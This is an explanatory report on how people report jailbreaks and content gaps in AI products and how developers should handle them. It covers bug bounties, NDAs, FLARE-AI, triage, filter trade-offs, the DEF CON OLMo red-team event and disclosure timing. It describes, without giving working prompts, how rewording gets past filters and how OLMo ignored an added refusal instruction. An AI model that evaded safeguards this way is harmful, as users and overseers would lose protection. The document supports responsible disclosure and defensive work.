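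Google pays for reports of some attacks on its AI products but refers problems with content to the reporting tools inside those products. Its reason, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. They add that Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A consumer who reports a content gap to a big developer will therefore usually do so through a form or a button and receive no reward.

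### What an NDA protects

An NDA's terms specify which information must stay secret and for how long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its NDA to all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Read literally, this would stop a participant from telling anyone that they had found a jailbreak, or that OpenAI had rejected it. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent.

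Some of this secrecy protects the public. A prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon is dangerous while it works, and the instructions remain dangerous after the company blocks the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They object that the NDAs have no end date and cover even the existence of a problem, which protects a company's reputation more than people's safety. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

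Testers get little in return for signing the NDA. It doesn't oblige the company to fix the gap or pay the tester, and it doesn't replace a safe harbour. Some people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. Katie Moussouris, who ran Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

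For some testers, an NDA may be worth signing for $50,000 or for access to a team that will take the finding seriously. Before signing, they should first ask whether the NDA covers things they already know. Someone who discovers a jailbreak by accident and then joins a programme to report it might give up the right to mention it at all. Other useful questions are when the duty of confidentiality ends, whether the tester may inform governments or other developers, and whether they may publish a general summary after a fix.

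Anthropic allows itself more freedom to publish when it reports a flaw to someone else. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before Anthropic publishes a software flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that this applies to flaws Anthropic reports to other organisations, not generally to reports it receives. The comparison isn't exact, because jailbreaks are harder to fix for good than software bugs, but that difference doesn't justify permanent silence about a jailbreak the company itself regards as resolved.

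### Coordinators, databases and authorities

CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems, can coordinate several companies at once and lets the finder remain anonymous. Its form is longer than most, with up to 29 fields, 13 of them required. Since CERT/CC handles security vulnerabilities, a report about a captain character that swears would probably be out of scope. A universal jailbreak that works on four companies' models would be a better fit, particularly if one of the companies hasn't responded.

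0DIN, the Mozilla programme with the scoring formula, also takes reports about different companies' models and coordinates between the finder and the developer, so it is worth trying if a technique affects several models. The form from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has 18 or more required fields. It is meant for organisations reporting security incidents, especially those affecting government or critical infrastructure, so an ordinary user has no reason to fill it in.

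Incident databases keep a public record but don't fix anything. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the media, and users can submit them, anonymously if they wish. AVID and the AIAAIC Repository take reports of vulnerabilities and harms involving any company. These records can be useful later. Piao and colleagues, for example, used 320 incidents from one of these databases to compare what goes wrong against what companies accept. But submitting a case may amount to publishing it, so testers should hold off while they wait for a fix.

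Illegal material needs a separate reporting route. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. The researchers name two hotlines, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Google directs people with illegal content to a legal reporting form, separate from its bounty program. Somebody who finds a sexual image of a real person can report it through such a form and to the police, without attaching the image until the police ask for it.

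A regulator is more likely to help with a pattern of unsafe replies than with a single one. It can compel a company to act, as Italy's data protection authority did with Replika. A complaint is stronger if it includes the dated report sent to the company and any response.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

A tester reporting the same gap to three developers and a coordinator may have to fill in four different forms. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to reduce this work. They surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (one run by the research organisation MITRE). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finding was already public, although people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

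The survey also found that most forms collected the name of the model and little else about the product. A developer may need to know the version, whether the user was on the website or in another company's app, and which country they were in, because different laws may apply.

FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
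- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions determine which others follow. Someone reporting a companion app that has already driven somebody to self-harm is asked about the harm, while someone reporting a possible attack is asked what an attacker would need. The captain has harmed nobody and is of little use to a criminal, so a report about him would be among the simplest.

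The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system affected, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably needn't be a real name. The full version has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence and any plans to publish. Security researchers had warned Longpre and colleagues that long forms put people off, while companies wanted as much detail as possible. Requiring only six fields is a sensible compromise, but testers who fill in only those will often get follow-up questions.

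After finishing the form, the reporter can download the report and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, agencies and databases, based on the reporter's answers, and sends the report to those the reporter selects. By default it keeps no copy. The report is in a format that other organisations' software can read, so recipients such as CERT/CC don't have to retype it.

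Sending a jailbreak to everyone on the list would be a mistake, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. While the gap is open, it is enough to tell the affected developers and perhaps one coordinator. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could abuse the report distribution system.

Answering yes to the question about child sexual abuse material stops the submission and shows guidance on the proper authorities. Some experts the designers consulted wanted to remove free-text boxes from such reports, because even a detailed description might be illegal.

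FLARE-AI is still new. Security researchers used real flaws they had found to test early versions, and the designers changed confusing terms and added an "unknown" option in response. The paper has no figures on whether companies respond sooner or fix more flaws when they receive FLARE-AI reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the project but point out that it depends on developers choosing to engage with it.

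### A model report

The table below shows how a good report and a weak report of the invented finding about the pirate captain might look. It covers FLARE-AI's six required fields and adds the details that help most with triage. The tester puts the exact request in a separate attachment so that staff can share the report without sharing the method.

| Field | Good report | Weak report |
|---|---|---|
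| Reporter | An adult user, with an email address for questions | "A concerned parent" |
| Product | Family story app, Android version 4.2, free adult account, English, standard content settings, memory off. The app doesn't show which model it uses | "Your app" |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 18:05 to 19:40 UTC. Start times of all conversations attached | "The other night" |
| Rule broken | The ban on swearing in the content rules dated 1 October 2026, copy attached | "This is a kids' app!!" |
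| Class of flaw | Repeatable content gap. No known harm, no illegal content | "Dangerous jailbreak" |
| Description | A pirate captain, created by the reporter and kept private, swears at a rival when the user words the request indirectly within the story | "The captain swears" |
| Steps to reproduce | Create the character from the attached profile. Open a new conversation and send the attached request once. Repeat in new conversations | "Just chat to him for a bit" |
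| How often | 7 of 20 conversations (95% interval: 18% to 57%). The plain request produced swearing in 0 of 20. A second person judged the replies without knowing which request produced them | "Every time" |
| Wordings tried | Eight. The 20 attempts all came after the reporter had chosen this one | Not stated |
| Possible impact | Children may read strong language. The reporter has tested one character and doesn't know whether others are affected | "Children will be scarred for life" |
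| Evidence | Full text of all 40 conversations, the character's profile and the list of words counted as swearing | One cropped screenshot |
| Disclosure | Not public, and nobody else has received it. The reporter may want to write about it and would like to discuss a date | "Fix this or I post it tomorrow" |
| Suggested remedy | Check whether the output filter recognises old-fashioned oaths, then repeat the test with other characters | "Do your job" |

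The weak report never mentions that the wording matters, so it would probably stall when someone at the company tried to check it. That person would open the app, ask a pirate captain to insult a rival and get a harmless insult about barnacles. The tester got the same result all 20 times with the plain request.

Even with the right wording, a quick check could miss the gap. If the true success rate is 35%, three attempts will all fail about 27% of the time. At 18%, the bottom of the interval, they will all fail about 55% of the time. A person who knows the rate will keep trying, but one who has read "every time" may close the report after one failed attempt.

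The company can't easily find the conversation in its records either, because the weak report omits the account, date and time. The report also leaves out which rule the captain broke and whether he was a public character, so the company can't easily judge how many children might meet him. The words "dangerous jailbreak" may get the report sent to a bounty team whose rules exclude it, and the threat to post tomorrow may get it sent to a lawyer.

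The cropped screenshot shows the captain's reply but not the user's message, so the company can't tell whether the user typed the oath and asked him to repeat it.

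## What a developer should do with a report

Suppose the good report about the pirate captain reaches the company behind the story app on the evening of Saturday 14 November. Two international standards cover what a software company does next. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) gives guidelines on receiving reports and publishing remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers how the company processes a report between those two steps. According to the contents list from DIN, the German standards body, ISO/IEC 29147 divides the work into preparation, receipt, verification, developing a remedy, release and post-release.

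The same order works for a content gap, but the company also has to decide whether the output is a fault. It may have to debate, for example, whether an eighteenth-century oath counts as swearing, whereas a leaked password is clearly a fault. The time limits below come mostly from companies and coordinators that handle software flaws, because few developers have published any for content gaps.

### From arrival to assignment

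The company should acknowledge the report within three working days, in this case by Wednesday. Anthropic promises this in its May 2026 bug bounty policy, but only for flaws in infrastructure and code. Reports of jailbreaks and harmful content go to a separate email address, with no stated deadline. Mindgard asks for an acknowledgement within seven days in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If it hears nothing after at least three attempts over 30 days or more, it may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Acknowledging a report takes a few minutes, so even a small company can do it within three working days. The reply should come from a person and include a reference number.

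Three days is too long if somebody may be in danger. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. A small company can't staff a night shift, but its report form can include a "someone may get hurt" box that triggers a phone call when ticked.

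The company should next try to reproduce the behaviour, and a week or two is a fair target when the report includes the exact request. The captain swore in 7 of 20 conversations, so the true rate could be as low as 18%. At that rate, 16 new attempts would give the company about a 96% chance of seeing the oath at least once. The company should also try other characters, which the reporter hadn't done, and look up the original conversations in its logs.

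Staff then compare the reply with the rule, ideally by having two people read the rule separately and judge the oath against it. If they disagree, the rule is unclear, and the company should rewrite it whatever it does about the captain. The reporter also deserves credit for revealing an unclear rule. Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, may pay $100 for a report that leads it only to update its documentation on a security risk.

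The company should send the reporter its severity rating and the reasons for it. Piao and colleagues review earlier research which found that slow replies, arguments over severity and limited feedback regularly frustrate people who report software bugs. Of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI reports, four had published a way of rating severity specifically for AI.

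One named person should then own the report until it closes. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that an organisation must track findings, rank them by risk, act on them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Otherwise, they write, the testing is "merely a performative exercise". If the story app runs on another company's model, that person may first need to find out whether the app's own filters can solve the problem or the model's developer has to help.

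### Deadlines, testing and telling people

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. For the captain, that would be 29 December. CERT/CC concedes that 45 days is "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization". It publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw and later if the fix requires fundamental changes, such as to the core of an operating system. Retraining a model is arguably a change of that kind and could justify a later date, unlike updating a filter. A reasonable target is therefore some protection within 45 days, even if the lasting fix comes later.

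Before announcing the fix, the company should rerun the original request, try rewordings of it, and send a few thousand ordinary requests to see what the fix wrongly blocks. Outsiders can help. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. The person who reported the gap can also help, since they know it well. But the app's terms probably forbid the test, so the company needs to invite them in writing.

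The company should tell the reporter what it found, what it changed and what still gets through. A short update every two weeks would save both sides follow-up emails. CERT/CC advises companies to presume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a problem means well. That is a good default for weak reports too, since a furious parent may still have found a real problem.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. CERT/CC forwards reports to affected companies as soon as practical, and often informs companies whose products aren't vulnerable. AI developers could do the same for jailbreaks that transfer between models.

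Developers could at least make clear that reporters may tell other companies about similar flaws in their products. In its bug bounty policy, Anthropic says it will never try to stop people from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but in the same section it asks them not to reveal a vulnerability's existence to any third party before Anthropic confirms in writing. Someone who finds the same flaw in two companies' products could reasonably wonder which sentence applies.

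### Fixes when no code is broken

The company can usually choose among five kinds of fix for a content gap. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Fix | Speed | Reach over variants | Cost in wrongly blocked content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the user-made character | Minutes, once somebody decides | That character only, and its creator can rebuild it | Very low, apart from the people who liked the character |
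| Add examples to a filter | Days to weeks | Similar wordings, sometimes a whole class of method | Possibly high, because the filter checks everybody's requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Potentially the widest, including wordings nobody has reported | Hard to predict, since the model may turn timid in unrelated stories |
| Change a feature | Hours to switch it off, weeks to redesign it | Every variant that depends on the feature | Every legitimate use of the feature, if the company switches it off |
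| Rewrite the rule | About a day | None, because the output stays the same | None, or less than before if the new rule allows more |

Removing a character makes sense when the character is the problem, such as a chatbot modelled on a classmate. It would achieve little with the pirate captain, because the reporter kept him private and the weakness may affect every other pirate on the platform. The easiest fix for him is probably to add old-fashioned oaths to the output filter's word list, since few innocent stories contain them. If other characters turn out to swear in modern English when users phrase the request indirectly, the company will need a filter that checks meaning, or a retrained model.

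Switching off a feature is sometimes the right fix, even though it blocks harmless uses too. If an image app undresses real people and the company can't stop it within a day, the company can disable edits to uploaded photographs of people until the problem is fixed. Users would then also be unable to remove a stranger from a holiday picture. On a companion app, the feature may be the reason people use the product, as Replika's users made clear when the company removed erotic roleplay.

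A company can combine quick and slow fixes. For example, it could switch off photo edits today, bring them back behind a new filter next week and retrain the model for its next release. It may also decide to leave a minor gap open. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub's policy as accepting a low risk "as a security/usability trade-off". Deciding not to fix a gap can be a fair answer to a report if the company says so openly and doesn't leave the reporter waiting for a fix.

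### What a filter costs

Suppose a filter on an image app blocks 95% of requests to undress real people and wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 is abusive, a million requests contain 100 abusive ones and 999,900 ordinary ones. The filter blocks 95 of the abusive requests and about 5,000 of the ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are abusive.

The abuse rate changes the result enormously, even though the filter stays the same:

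| Abusive requests per million | Abuse stopped | Abuse missed | Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | Ordinary requests blocked for each abusive one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 4,950 | 0.5 |

Whether 53 wrong blocks are acceptable for each right one depends on what the blocks prevent and what they disrupt. Most people would probably accept 53 failed photo edits to prevent one nude picture of a real woman, but hardly anyone would accept as many ruined pirate scenes to prevent one swear word. Some wrong blocks also do harm. A companion app's filter that is meant to stop encouragement of self-harm may cut off someone who is trying to say how bad they feel.

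Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". As a result, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter often reaches only material that is probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model, which is partly why its users met so many refusals.

A second check can reduce the number of ordinary requests blocked by mistake. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews everything the first filter flags, clears 90% of the ordinary requests and still blocks 95% of the abusive ones. At the lowest abuse rate, the two together stop about 90 abusive requests per million and wrongly block about 500 ordinary ones. Compared with using the first filter alone, the company misses about five more abusive requests but wrongly blocks about 4,500 fewer ordinary ones. It also has to pay for the second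 model, and the users it clears have to wait for the review.

A determined user can still reword the request, and in ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of getting past the first filter at least once. The company therefore also needs to notice when an account is refused nine times in a row.

### The OLMo exercise

A company may handle a report carefully and still disagree with the reporter about whether it describes a flaw. This happened repeatedly at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2024, where organisers invited the public to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event mostly from the judges' side, since several of them worked on OLMo's safety programme.

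The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To state that intent, they wrote a model card, a public description of what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately filled it with claims that no model could satisfy. Participants typed prompts into a web page, then wrote an argument that the replies contradicted the card. The system recorded every prompt and reply, so they could not show the judges only the failures.

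The judges checked whether a flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. They did the quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage as insignificant.

Many hackers submitted a single prompt that had produced harmful output. In software security, one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. The judges replied that every language model fails sometimes, so one bad reply might reflect a known failure rate or a lucky guess. They wanted evidence that the model failed systematically on a particular kind of request.

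The judges changed the rules on the first day to keep people interested, offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants sent in so many one-off jailbreaks that the judges had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated first by the demand for more evidence and then by the loss of the small prizes. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

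The judges were right that one reply doesn't establish a rate, but their rule left volunteers to measure it. The developer of a consumer product can rerun a prompt a thousand times at little cost and with no risk to its account, so a single alarming reply should be enough to make the developer run its own test, even if it pays only for more complete work. The rate hardly matters for some content, such as nude pictures of real people, because a single picture has already done harm.

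Participants and judges also had to work out which part of the system had failed. A separate model, WildGuard, was supposed to filter harmful requests. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the event's version was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo to answer again with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo could ignore that instruction, so the filter was easier to get around than a guaranteed refusal would have been. The participants didn't know this, just as a user of the story app doesn't know how its filters connect. Before disputing a report, a developer should check that its safeguards are running as designed.

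The panel didn't always have the knowledge to judge harm. Some requests were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some outputs were taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The organisers could consult legal and other experts nearby. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

The panel did this with legal advice. A policy researcher noticed that the card's claim to support all common uses seemed to cover such advice, and showed OLMo giving it, sometimes wrongly. The panel rewrote the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. That seems optimistic, because although a company that builds on OLMo may read the card, few people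 who use a chatbot will. The rewritten card also did nothing to stop the model from giving legal advice.

### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want people who report jailbreaks to be able to argue their case, much as DEF CON participants could at the judges' table. Even Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several developers, finds that companies dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

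They ask developers to make several changes now. NDAs should let people inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Each developer should publish its standard for a severe jailbreak in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply it. An independent expert should hear appeals from reporters who disagree with the company's rating. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include these cases in its published statistics.

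Reporting channels should also stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers should share data on jailbreaks and remedies with each other, and the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement among its members to do this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would take reports about any participating developer's models. It would check reporters' identities, rate each jailbreak against one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a developer-financed fund, and report how long each company had taken to fix its models. Their example is CERT/CC, which does much of this for software.

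### Objections to the proposals

Open channels attract weak reports, as the DEF CON judges found after two days with fewer than 500 people. Language models make the problem worse by writing plausible reports about flaws that don't exist, and Anthropic already reserves the right to close such reports in its bug bounty. McGregor and colleagues favour a reputation system, which would put reports from people with a good record first. That would save time, but a parent reporting for the first time has no record. It would be fairer to sort new reporters' work by whether it includes the exact request and the number of attempts.

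Good reports can also arrive faster than developers can act on them. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software, and human reviewers check the findings before it reports them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the rest may be recent or already fixed without Anthropic's knowledge. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company agrees on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. A clearing house could do the same and merge duplicates, so that several developers don't each sort the same reports.

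Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies already leave some reports unacknowledged because they fear lawsuits. The same fear could make them resist a central record. The two note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but later retreated from that position. Even if a company refuses to answer a report, the reporter still has a dated copy and perhaps an automated reply, and a court may think worse of a company that knew and did nothing. If a clearing house published only totals, as the proposal suggests, that would limit what it revealed about any single case.

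The danger of gathering working jailbreaks in one place is harder to deal with. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising information about unfixed flaws would create a target for attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids this by storing no reports by default. A clearing house couldn't do that, because it has to keep a jailbreak at least long enough to rate it and coordinate the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that it host shared data for training filters, which would mean keeping examples for longer. It could reduce the risk by deleting harmful outputs after rating them and leaving the exact prompts only with the affected developers after the fix. But someone who broke in during the embargo would still find methods that worked on several companies' models.

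Small companies would find much of this expensive. A developer with six employees can't staff a year-round bounty or keep an independent expert available for appeals. Longpre and colleagues add that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which can afford to connect them to their own systems. The story app's owner could reasonably just monitor a mailbox, make one person responsible for it and publicly promise to answer within three working days.

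Since the developers would finance the bounties, the clearing house would also need other money for its running costs. Otherwise, its ratings would depend on funding from the companies it was rating. Its identity checks would exclude people who want to stay anonymous, including some teenagers who have good reason to. And because Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed it for severe jailbreaks of the most capable models, it would probably reject a report like the pirate captain one. The case for it is strongest for jailbreaks that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks and work on several companies' models. For most of what community testers find, a quick and honest answer from the company that runs the product would help more.

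## Whether and when to publish

The tester who reported the pirate captain to the company also said they might want to write about him. People who find software flaws argued for years about whether and when to publish, and their three positions also apply to consumer AI products. Full disclosure means publishing a working method immediately. Coordinated disclosure means reporting privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. The third position is to report privately and never publish.

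### The three positions

One argument for full disclosure is that the gap affects users today, and they can't avoid it if nobody tells them about it. Secrecy may also protect them less than it seems to, because other people may already have found the method and be sharing it on Discord. Some finders publish because a company that ignored an email may act quickly once the finding is in the news. Citing *Time* magazine, Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator began publishing techniques after several companies had ignored private warnings.

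Users only need to know that the gap exists. A parent doesn't need to know which wording makes the captain swear to decide whether a child should use the story app. Publishing the wording mostly helps people who want to use it.

A finder who sets a publication deadline keeps the method private while the company works on a fix, but the company can't prolong the silence by doing nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt the older software norms, under which a finder said nothing publicly for a few months but could still warn other affected companies in private.

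The weakness of a publication deadline is that the method for exploiting a content gap may still partly work when the deadline arrives. Publishing then exposes the people the finder was trying to protect, but backing down makes the deadline an empty threat, and the company may take the next one less seriously.

Anthropic said it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, The Decoder reported when Fable 5 returned. If so, a published method, or a close variant, may keep working for some people long after the fix. Supporters of private reporting can use this to argue that the finder should tell only the company.

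But then nobody outside the company can tell whether it did anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly companies respond to jailbreaks. They also warn that finders who feel ignored may publish after all, for attention, in retaliation or to force a fix. Their example of what can happen when a company mistreats finders is an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

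### A simple model of the harm

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose a gap in an image app lets people make humiliating pictures of others, and the harm is measured as pictures per day times days until the fix. People make 2 pictures a day while few know the method, and 20 a day once it is public. The fix takes 5 days if the tester publishes at once, 30 days if the tester reports the gap privately with a deadline, and 120 days if the tester reports it privately without one. If the method is already viral when the tester finds it, people make 15 pictures a day whatever the tester does.

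| The tester's choice | Few people know the method | The method is already viral |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method at once | 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Report privately with a deadline | 2 × 30 = 60 | 15 × 30 = 450 |
| Report privately without a deadline | 2 × 120 = 240 | 15 × 120 = 1,800 |

The deadline is the best choice while few people know the method, but publishing at once is much better when the method is viral. The threshold is low, since publishing at once is better than a 30-day deadline when people are already making more than about 3.3 pictures a day. No tester could tell 2 pictures a day from 4, so testers can't use the model to decide close cases. Its results are still a reason to search the usual forums for the method before deciding anything else.

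Companies also miss deadlines. Suppose few people know the method, the company does nothing for 45 days, and the tester then publishes the method and gets a fix 5 days later. The total is 2 × 45 + 20 × 5 = 190. Setting a deadline would still do better on average than publishing at once if companies meet it at least about 70% of the time.

These totals assume a complete fix, which content gaps rarely get. Suppose harm continues at 10% of its earlier daily rate for 180 days after the fix. That adds 0.1 × 20 × 180 = 360 pictures if the method is public, but 0.1 × 2 × 180 = 36 if few people know it.

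| The tester's choice, when few people know the method | Before the fix | After the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method at once | 100 | 360 | 460 |
| Set a deadline, then publish the method | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| Report privately and never publish | 240 | 36 | 276 |
| Set a deadline, then publish a summary without the method | 60 | 36 | 96 |

If the fix is only partial, publishing the method on the deadline is worse than never publishing it, because the harm returns to 2 pictures a day, the level before the fix. Publishing a summary keeps the pressure of a deadline without increasing the harm, as long as readers can't work out the method from it.

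When the method is already viral, publishing it at once is still better than setting a quiet deadline, because its total is lower, at 460 against 720. A public warning that leaves the method out would do better than either if it brought a fix just as fast, because the total would be 15 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 × 180 = 345.

The model treats every picture as equally harmful and assumes the gap will stay secret for 30 days, though a second finder could post it on day three. It doesn't count the harm avoided when users read a warning and stop uploading photographs. It also leaves out the quality of the fix, and a fix rushed out in 5 days is more likely to be a crude filter that blocks innocent requests. The model covers only one gap, but companies deal with finders repeatedly, and a company that has seen one finder publish on the stated date may answer the next one sooner.

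### Evidence that publicity speeds up fixes

The model's most important assumption is that publication cuts the wait from 30 days to 5. The evidence for such an effect comes from software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published a journal version in 2010, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

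The two estimates lead to opposite answers in the model. Taking 29 days off a 30-day wait leaves 1 day and a total of 20 pictures, far below the 60 for a private report with a deadline. But "137% more likely" may mean that the chance of a patch on any given day is 2.37 times as high. An average wait of 30 days would then fall to about 13, and the total would be about 250, well above the 60. Neither total is a forecast for an image app, but together they show that good evidence of an effect can leave the choice open, because the answer depends on the size of the effect.

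A later analysis of the data also casts some doubt on the effect. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that analyses software engineering data, plotted how long the published and unpublished flaws, which date from 2001 to 2003, had gone without a patch. The raw curves went against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the 29-day figure, but it doesn't refute the study, because finders may publish different kinds of flaws from those they report privately, and a raw plot doesn't adjust for that.

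Another analysis, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports the analysts' conclusion that releasing exploit code, a working tool for the attack, before a patch gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies hurry. Because the sample included only exploited flaws, it can't show what happens after a typical disclosure.

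The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues studied publishing information about a flaw, while Kenna and Cyentia studied releasing a tool to exploit it. Announcing a flaw could well put pressure on a vendor, while releasing the tool mainly helps attackers. A working jailbreak prompt is much more like an exploit tool than an announcement of a flaw.

There are reasons to doubt that any of this applies to chatbots. Researchers can look up when a software patch was released, but a fix to a content gap has no comparable date. A study could record a fix within a day even if the company had blocked only the exact published wording and fifty variants still worked. Publicity might, however, get results faster than it did with the software of 2002, because a chatbot's developer can change the product for everyone at once. The companies differ too. A small companion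 app may have no press staff, and a story about its weak filters might even bring it customers.

### How long to wait

According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the company, so the company can't extend the deadline by not replying. A tester who sets a deadline alone should also count from the first attempt and keep a copy of that message.

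The *Disclosure Policy* of RCE Security, a small security firm, is stricter about vendors that don't reply. The firm usually sets a publication date 14 days after its first message and publishes immediately if the vendor hasn't answered by then. It says that in 95% of its past cases, a vendor silent for 14 days probably wasn't going to answer at all. A vendor that replies with good reasons can have up to 45 days, or longer if it gives a detailed explanation, but the firm expects an update at least every two weeks.

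Anthropic gives vendors shorter deadlines for worse flaws. That makes sense for software, because customers need to know about a dangerous flaw to protect themselves. A content gap needs one date for telling users that it exists and another for publishing the method. If the potential harm is worse, the first date should be earlier and the second later.

For an ordinary content gap, 45 days is a sensible default wait before publishing, with a reminder to the company after 14. That is long enough to add a filter and do some testing, and many people who handle flaw reports will be familiar with the period. A tester can agree to wait longer if the company has to retrain a model and says when it expects to finish. If the method is already spreading, a week is enough before a public warning, since waiting longer protects hardly anybody.

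The tester should give the planned publication date in the first message and invite the company to propose another, because a date first mentioned in a later, angry email looks like a threat.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, added violent or sexual content that nobody had asked for. A request about a traffic accident sometimes returned a sexualised picture of a woman.

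*Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes how Jones reported a problem with an AI product through Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team replied that the problem was outside its remit and that he should contact OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the product used. Microsoft closed the case, and OpenAI didn't answer him. In December he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, but he deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he do so.

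Jones then met US Senate staff in February 2024, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the agency confirmed receiving his letter that day but made no further comment. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal channels, which Jones had already tried. Both companies said they had investigated immediately and found nothing wrong with their existing safeguards.

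Microsoft never withdrew the product, but later some requests like those Jones had reported stopped working. AIWI takes this as a sign that Microsoft changed something after the public scrutiny. That is likely, though Jones's letters weren't the only pressure on the company. Explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, allegedly made in part with Copilot Designer, had also been circulating, and Microsoft announced new blocks in response.

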